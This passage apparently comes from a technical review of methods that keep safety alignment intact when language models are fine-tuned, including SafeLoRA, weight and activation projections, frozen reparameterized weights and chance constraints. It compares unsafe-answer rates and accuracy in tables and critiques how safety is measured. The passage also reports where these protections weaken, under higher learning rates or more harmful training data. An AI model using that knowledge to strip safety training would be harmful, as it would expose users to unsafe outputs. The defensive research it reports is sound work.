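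*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) compared SafeLoRA with ordinary LoRA on four models, using 1,840 safety questions and Llama Guard as the judge model. The table shows the most accurate version of each model from 20 combinations of settings and training length. All figures are percentages.

| Model and task | Accuracy before | With LoRA | With SafeLoRA | Unsafe before | With LoRA | With SafeLoRA |
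|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, maths | 9.7 | 35.8 | 32.7 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 45.9 | 68.5 | 67.8 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, maths | 57.7 | 72.8 | 79.1 | 27.0 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, maths | 44.4 | 76.8 | 81.6 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science | 48.1 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, science | 23.7 | 77.7 | 75.9 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 9.7 |

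SafeLoRA reduced unsafe answers after maths training, and both Qwen models became more accurate. After science training, both 8B models were less accurate and less safe with SafeLoRA than with ordinary LoRA. The method does not guarantee that alignment training changed only the weights that matter for safety, or that every harmful change lies outside the subspace.

### Constraining weights and activations together

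A projection can also use the signals that harmful prompts produce inside the model. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, start from a single layer that multiplies its input activations h by its weights W. If both change slightly, the product changes by about

WΔh + ΔWh.

If a weight W is 2 and an activation h is 3, raising each by 0.1 increases their product by 0.51. The first-order approximation, WΔh + hΔW, gives 0.5 because it omits ΔWΔh. Peng and colleagues conclude that limiting only the weights or only the activations can't preserve safety.

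This is true of one layer in isolation. In a whole model, though, the activations for a given prompt change only if earlier weights have changed, so a tight enough limit on all the weights would bound both terms. Their weight constraint covers only one matrix in each of the middle layers. The other weights can still change the activations, so the second constraint is not redundant.

Some methods constrain the weights by recording the activations that enter each chosen matrix when the model refuses harmful prompts. They then project weight updates onto directions in which those activations have almost no component. For example, if the recorded activations are always (1, 0), a proposed weight change of (0.3, 0.4) becomes (0, 0.4), which leaves the output for those activations unchanged. A new harmful prompt that produces (0.8, 0.6) still changes the output by 0.24. The proof that outputs are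 preserved covers only the recorded activations, and the same prompts can produce different activations as training changes other weights.

One fine-tuning method constrains activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. On harmful prompts, the method penalises changes to 100 selected features associated with refusals.

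They fine-tuned four models on 5,000 harmless examples for each of three tasks: labelling the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), sorting news stories by topic (AG News) and solving grade-school maths problems (GSM8K). A classifier then flagged unsafe answers to harmful prompts. The table shows averages over the tasks, in per cent.

| Model | Unsafe, ordinary fine-tuning | Unsafe, both constraints | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, both constraints |
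|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.5 | 10.8 | 85.0 | 85.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.0 | 9.8 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.5 | 24.2 | 85.8 | 85.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.2 | 10.1 | 90.7 | 91.6 |

The improvement is large, but it doesn't show that both constraints are necessary. In a separate comparison on Mistral, 19.3% of answers were unsafe with the weight constraint alone and 23.8% with both, though accuracy was higher with both (86.2%, compared with 82.2%). On Llama 2, the paper reports an average of 17.8% unsafe answers with the weight constraint alone, but its unsafe rates for the three tasks average 14.5%, much closer to the 12.8% with both.

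Stronger fine-tuning also removed much of the protection. When the learning rate increased from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴, the unsafe rate rose from 35% to 68% with both constraints and from 53% to 80% without them.

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, show more directly how limiting what fine-tuning can change affects safety. They froze part of a safety-trained Llama 2 7B before fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning all the weights gave a harm score of 53.8, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak. Freezing the 10% of weights most relevant to safety reduced the score to 34.0, freezing 30% to 21.4 and freezing 50% to 18.4. They then rotated the coordinates of the weights to line up with the activations produced by safety examples. Freezing 10% of the rotated weights gave a score of 14.7, lower than freezing half of the original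 ones, which suggests that the directions in which the model could change mattered more here than how much it could change.

### Limiting the share of prompts that get worse

A model can satisfy a constraint on average safety and still become much less safe on some prompts. Suppose a developer measures how fine-tuning changes the log-probability of a safe answer on 100 harmful prompts. On 90 prompts it rises by 0.5 nats, and on the other ten it falls by 5 nats, which makes the safe answer about 150 times less likely. The average fall is only 0.05 nats, so the model meets a limit of 0.1.

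*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) instead limits the share of prompts on which the model gets noticeably worse. In the paper's experiments, the model may worsen by more than 0.1 nats on at most 5% of safety prompts, so the example above exceeds the limit.

Counting failures gives training no slope to follow, so they replace the count with a ramp that is never below it. If a prompt worsens by Δ nats, the ramp is

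max(1 + 10(Δ − 0.1), 0),

which simplifies to 10Δ when Δ is positive and zero otherwise. Keeping its average below 0.05 is the same as keeping the average worsening below 0.005 nats, with improvements counted as zero. With these settings, then, the method does limit an average, but one that improvements can't offset and with a very low ceiling. It is also conservative. If every prompt worsened by 0.01 nats, none would reach the threshold of 0.1, but the ramp would still reject the model.

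The algorithm enforces this limit by filtering each training step, a method borrowed from the control barrier functions that keep a car at a safe distance. If g is the average ramp value minus 0.05, the filter finds the direction closest to the proposed update along which g rises no faster than κ times the remaining margin. If g and its slope are known exactly and the steps are infinitely small, g provably never rises above zero.

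Real training departs from these assumptions. The experiments estimate g from ten safety prompts at a time, which is a crude way to enforce a 5% limit. They also set κ so that one step may use up the whole predicted margin. The filter reserves no room for curvature, unlike Cao and colleagues' projection for robot controllers. The optimiser, AdamW, also rescales the step separately for each weight, so the actual step can differ from the one that passed the filter. Peng and colleagues' weight projection has the same problem if it acts only on the gradients.

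Entesari and Fazlyab trained three models on 5,000 safe answers. They then fine-tuned each one on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful, for 20 passes through the data. The table shows the results, in per cent, when the other half were maths problems.

| Model and measure | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeLoRA | Chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B, unsafe | 35.0 | 63.7 | 35.8 | 36.0 |
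| Qwen 3.5 4B, accuracy | 17.0 | 63.3 | 13.5 | 26.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, unsafe | 54.6 | 68.1 | 50.1 | 54.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, accuracy | 25.0 | 30.0 | 25.8 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsafe | 78.6 | 89.4 | 77.8 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | 17.5 | 35.5 | 17.3 | 26.8 |

The chance constraint kept the unsafe rate close to its starting value on all three models and still allowed some learning. SafeLoRA also kept the rate close to its starting value, but it removed everything two of the models had learned about maths. Neither method makes an unsafe model safe. The preliminary training had raised Llama's unsafe rate from 55.3% to 78.6%, and the constraint then kept it near the higher figure.

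Raising the share of harmful training examples tests how well each method preserves safety. The table gives unsafe rates, in per cent, after training on film reviews. The two studies used different models and training settings, so only the columns for the same model are comparable.

| Harmful share of the data | Llama 2 7B, ordinary | Llama 2 7B, weight and activation constraints | Qwen 3.5 4B, ordinary | Qwen 3.5 4B, chance constraint |
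|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72.7 | 10.5 | 42.5 | 31.1 |
| 10% | 78.9 | 20.0 | 43.7 | 32.5 |
| 20% (Llama) or 25% (Qwen) | 74.9 | 22.6 | 51.6 | 33.9 |
| 50% | 82.0 | 30.8 | 54.6 | 34.0 |

As the share of harmful data grew, the unsafe rate tripled under the weight and activation constraints but stayed nearly steady under the chance constraint. However, the chance constraint reduced accuracy on maths, which fell from 39.5% with 5% harmful data to 26.7% with 50%, while ordinary fine-tuning stayed above 63%.

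### When a safety score measures lost ability

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that some of the apparent loss of safety after fine-tuning is a loss of coherence. They trained models on multiple-choice science questions, which have one-letter answers. Some models then answered safety questions with single letters, and Llama Guard rated many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Qwen3 4B's unsafe rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7% with ordinary LoRA but fell to 5.8% with SafeLoRA, partly because SafeLoRA kept the answers coherent.

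A model can also look safer because it has lost the ability to answer questions well, including harmful ones. Sabbaghi and colleagues report that a Llama 3 model trained to resist tampering became less harmful during maths fine-tuning, but its helpfulness score had fallen to about 0.1.

The criticism applies most strongly to the film-review and news results, because those tasks also train models to give very short answers. Peng and colleagues used only harmless examples in their main tests, so their models trained almost entirely on labels in those two tasks. They measured general instruction-following only after other fine-tuning tasks. Entesari and Fazlyab's harmful examples include written responses, so any distortion in their results is probably greatest when only 5% of the data are harmful. The criticism applies less to the maths results, because the training answers are worked solutions,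 and to FRPO's results, because its evaluation covered helpfulness and several other abilities alongside safety.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable another language model finds the text, next to every safety score. High perplexity is a warning that the answers may be incoherent. Even when answers are coherent, the choice of test prompts can reverse a conclusion about safety. After maths fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original model on one set of harmful prompts, SORRY-Bench, and less safe on another, drawn from BeaverTails. The rate of unsafe answers also generally rose during the first one or two passes through the training data and then fell, so a model tested only once may be at its least safe or may have partly recovered.
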